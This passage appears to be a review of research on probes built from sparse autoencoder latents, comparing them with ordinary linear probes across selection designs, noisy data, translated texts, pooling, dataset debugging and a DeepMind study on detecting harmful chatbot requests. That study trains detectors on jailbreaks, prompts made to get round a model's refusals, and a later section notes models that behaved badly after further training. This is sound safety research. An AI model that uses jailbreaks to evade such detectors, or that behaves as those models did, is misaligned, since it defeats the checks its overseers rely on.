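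$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P\,\cup\,S} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

where $P$ is the set of baselines, $S$ is the set of SAE probes, and each term is the test AUC of whichever method won on validation.

The gain can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation score would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test.

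With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test AUC. On Llama, SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks but did not significantly improve results overall. The design may slightly disadvantage SAEs, since each added candidate could be selected because it scored well on validation by chance. But SAE probes also did worse on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with baselines directly.

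The choice of layer could matter too. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A probe on the whole activation can combine many weak signals at almost any layer, but a sparse probe depends on whether the concept has its own latents at the chosen layer. In the French example above, a single latent identified French poorly at layer 12 but almost perfectly at layers 5 and 23. Testing each method at its own best layer would have been fairer, though the choice of layer probably matters less with 16 or 128 latents than with one.

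### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

SAE probes were expected to have an advantage when training data was scarce or imbalanced. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training texts from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, even though the selection rule chose them on up to 40 datasets. With very few training texts, it often chose them only because several methods had perfect validation scores and the tie-break favoured SAEs.

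The label-noise experiment trained probes with up to half of the labels flipped and tested them on correct labels. The validation labels were noisy too, so the experiment omitted the selection step and compared logistic regression with one SAE probe on 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on many individual tasks but worse on average.

Early results from the same project, on about 60 datasets, were more favorable to SAEs. An SAE probe beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training texts. With 30% of the labels flipped, it beat the best baseline on more than 40% of datasets. The team concluded at the time that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit.

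A 27% win rate doesn't show that SAE probes are useful, because they lost or tied the other 73% of the time. Winning on some tasks helps only if the researcher can tell in advance which ones. The quiver design tests whether validation scores are accurate enough to do this. The early analysis had also used test scores to choose both its SAE and its best baseline, which nobody could do in practice. Several other early findings in favour of SAEs disappeared once the team built stronger baselines, as described below.

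### Texts unlike the training texts

An ordinary probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training texts, while a latent for the concept itself should keep working on new kinds of text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks by changing the test texts, such as by translating some into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed texts.

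One task is to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent for it, number 122774, has an AUC of 0.999 on English texts but 0.64 on French texts. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Despite its near-perfect top-1 score in English, the latent detects the English phrase rather than the broader concept of a living room.

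They also checked whether irrelevant latents were to blame. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Pruning all but the most relevant latent raised AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. For the task of identifying politicians, they report in the main text of the preprint that pruning increased AUC by 0.077. This is most likely a slip for a decrease, because they also conclude there that the task needs all eight latents, and in the appendix they count it as a failure of pruning.

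Even where pruning helped, it recovered little of what the probes had lost. The latents' descriptions were also an unreliable guide. In the "living room" task, the latent ranked last was described as being for scientific experiments, yet it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.648.

### Using every token

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better than a baseline at detecting text related to biological weapons. Their SAE probe used each latent's largest value in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Their baseline likewise used the largest value of each activation coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, since a single coordinate has no particular meaning.

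They tried the same pooling on a random sample of their tasks. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of these tasks. With pooling, the share rose to 19.6%. Then they gave the baseline a way to use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $v$ measures the concept, and the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. Suppose a text has three tokens with concept values of 0, 0 and 6, and values of $x_t \cdot q$ of 0, 0 and 3. The third token gets 91% of the weight, so the score is about 5.5, compared with 2 for a plain average.

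With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The table gives AUCs for four of the tasks. The SAE column favors SAEs because it reports the best of six SAE probes, chosen after the fact.

| Task | Ordinary probe, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
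| Second sentence neither follows nor contradicts | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Most of the SAE's apparent gain of 0.066 on hate speech, found by comparing only the first two columns, seems to come from using more of the text. The win rates are based on few tasks. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, but the detailed results list 46, and the three rates correspond to one, nine and four of those.

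Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Their SAE probes pooled over tokens, used all the latents and converted each one to "on" or "off", but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baselines used only a single token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own pooled experiments, converting latents to on or off made the probes worse.

### Finding faults in a dataset

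Researchers can look up what an SAE latent fires on, which makes it easier to notice when a probe is right for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on three different news subjects, which would be very unlikely if it represented any one of them. The same latent scored 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts, and they concluded that it tracked text length. Ordinary probes scored 1.000 on at least two of the news tasks, possibly because they also used length.

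Another latent distinguished human writing from a chatbot's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the last token of each text and found that the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

They later found that they could have caught this without an SAE, when they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs were still more convenient, because sites such as Neuronpedia already show what many latents fire on. An SAE also separates a probe's clues into different latents, whereas a secondary clue may be hard to see in an ordinary probe's single direction.

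One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. An ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco.

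On sentences where the models' vote differed from CoLA's label, the single latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe did, and much more often than the ordinary probe. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so if the latent did better on the mislabelled sentences, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. It may still be a good tool for finding suspicious labels.

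### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAE probes on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. The two studies share some authors, including Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent.

The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. For training, Smith and colleagues combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used other datasets and new jailbreaks.

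An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of text and above 0.999 on new kinds. Probes with a single latent couldn't even fit the training set. Probes with five or more latents came close to the ordinary probe on familiar text but did distinctly worse on new kinds, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

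Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. On familiar texts, their AUC was about 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activation. On the new texts, it was 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 lower with the further-trained one. The SAEs seem to lose some of the information that carries over to new attacks.

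While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best for this task fired on question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from a fix to the data that came from inspecting an SAE. They think they might have found the flaw without the SAE, but aren't sure.

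After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made SAE research a lower priority, but it still recommends SAEs for exploring unexplained model behaviour.

### Is the SAE at fault?

A probe on SAE latents may do worse than an ordinary probe even if the SAE has found the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations for the gap. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The SAE may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or accidental patterns may have latents as clean as those for the real concept, so limiting the probe to a few latents wouldn't help it pick the right ones.

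Artificial data can rule out the first explanation because its labels match the true features exactly. On the SynthSAEBench activations described earlier, supervised probes detected features with an F1 score of 0.974, while SAEs scored about 0.88, so the shortfall came from the SAEs, at least in that setting.

For real models, researchers disagree about how to read the results. In his MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) takes the negative probing results as a sign that SAEs may not capture a model's true concepts. But Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, expects that even an SAE that perfectly split activations into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a question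 about classification rather than SAEs specifically.

Nanda replied that he would have accepted slightly worse SAE probes, but that a large gap suggests either that the SAE hasn't found the right concepts or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts. The synthetic result somewhat supports his suspicion about SAEs. But Marks's point still limits what a failure on any one task can show, since nobody knows whether a language model has a single concept of harmful intent.

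Better SAEs might narrow the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, released between 2023 and 2024, with 16-latent probes on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

Karvonen and colleagues use sparse probing in SAEBench to compare how well different SAEs isolate known concepts. An SAE can outscore every other SAE on this test and still classify less accurately than an ordinary probe. The results above undermine the claim that people with labelled data should use SAE latents to classify it, but not the use of sparse probing to compare SAEs.

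Researchers can look through an SAE's latents for something unexpected, whereas they can train an ordinary probe only after thinking of a concept and labelling examples of it. The question-mark latent is a small example. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a larger one, involving models that began to behave badly after further training. The team looked for the latents whose activity changed most after that training, which gave it candidates to investigate without a labelled dataset of causes. Sparse probing accuracy is weak evidence of how often such a search succeeds, because every benchmark task starts from a concept that someone has already named.

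*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs show strong potential for improving generalisation and steering in models that process images. This doesn't overturn the text results, but it is a reason not to extend them to every kind of model. Kantamneni and colleagues also allow that SAEs may be useful for other tasks.

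Marks sees more value in a third use, where the researcher knows what is wrong with a classifier but lacks the data to fix it. His example is SHIFT, a method he helped develop. To remove gender bias from a classifier of professions, a person switches off the latents that seem to represent gender, without needing labelled examples that separate gender from profession. SAEBench based its test of removing this bias on SHIFT.

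However, the standard demonstration of SHIFT was easier than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that the method still works with only latents from the very start of the model, where an activation represents little more than the current token. Marks accepts that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and says this makes him less confident that SHIFT will succeed on harder cases.
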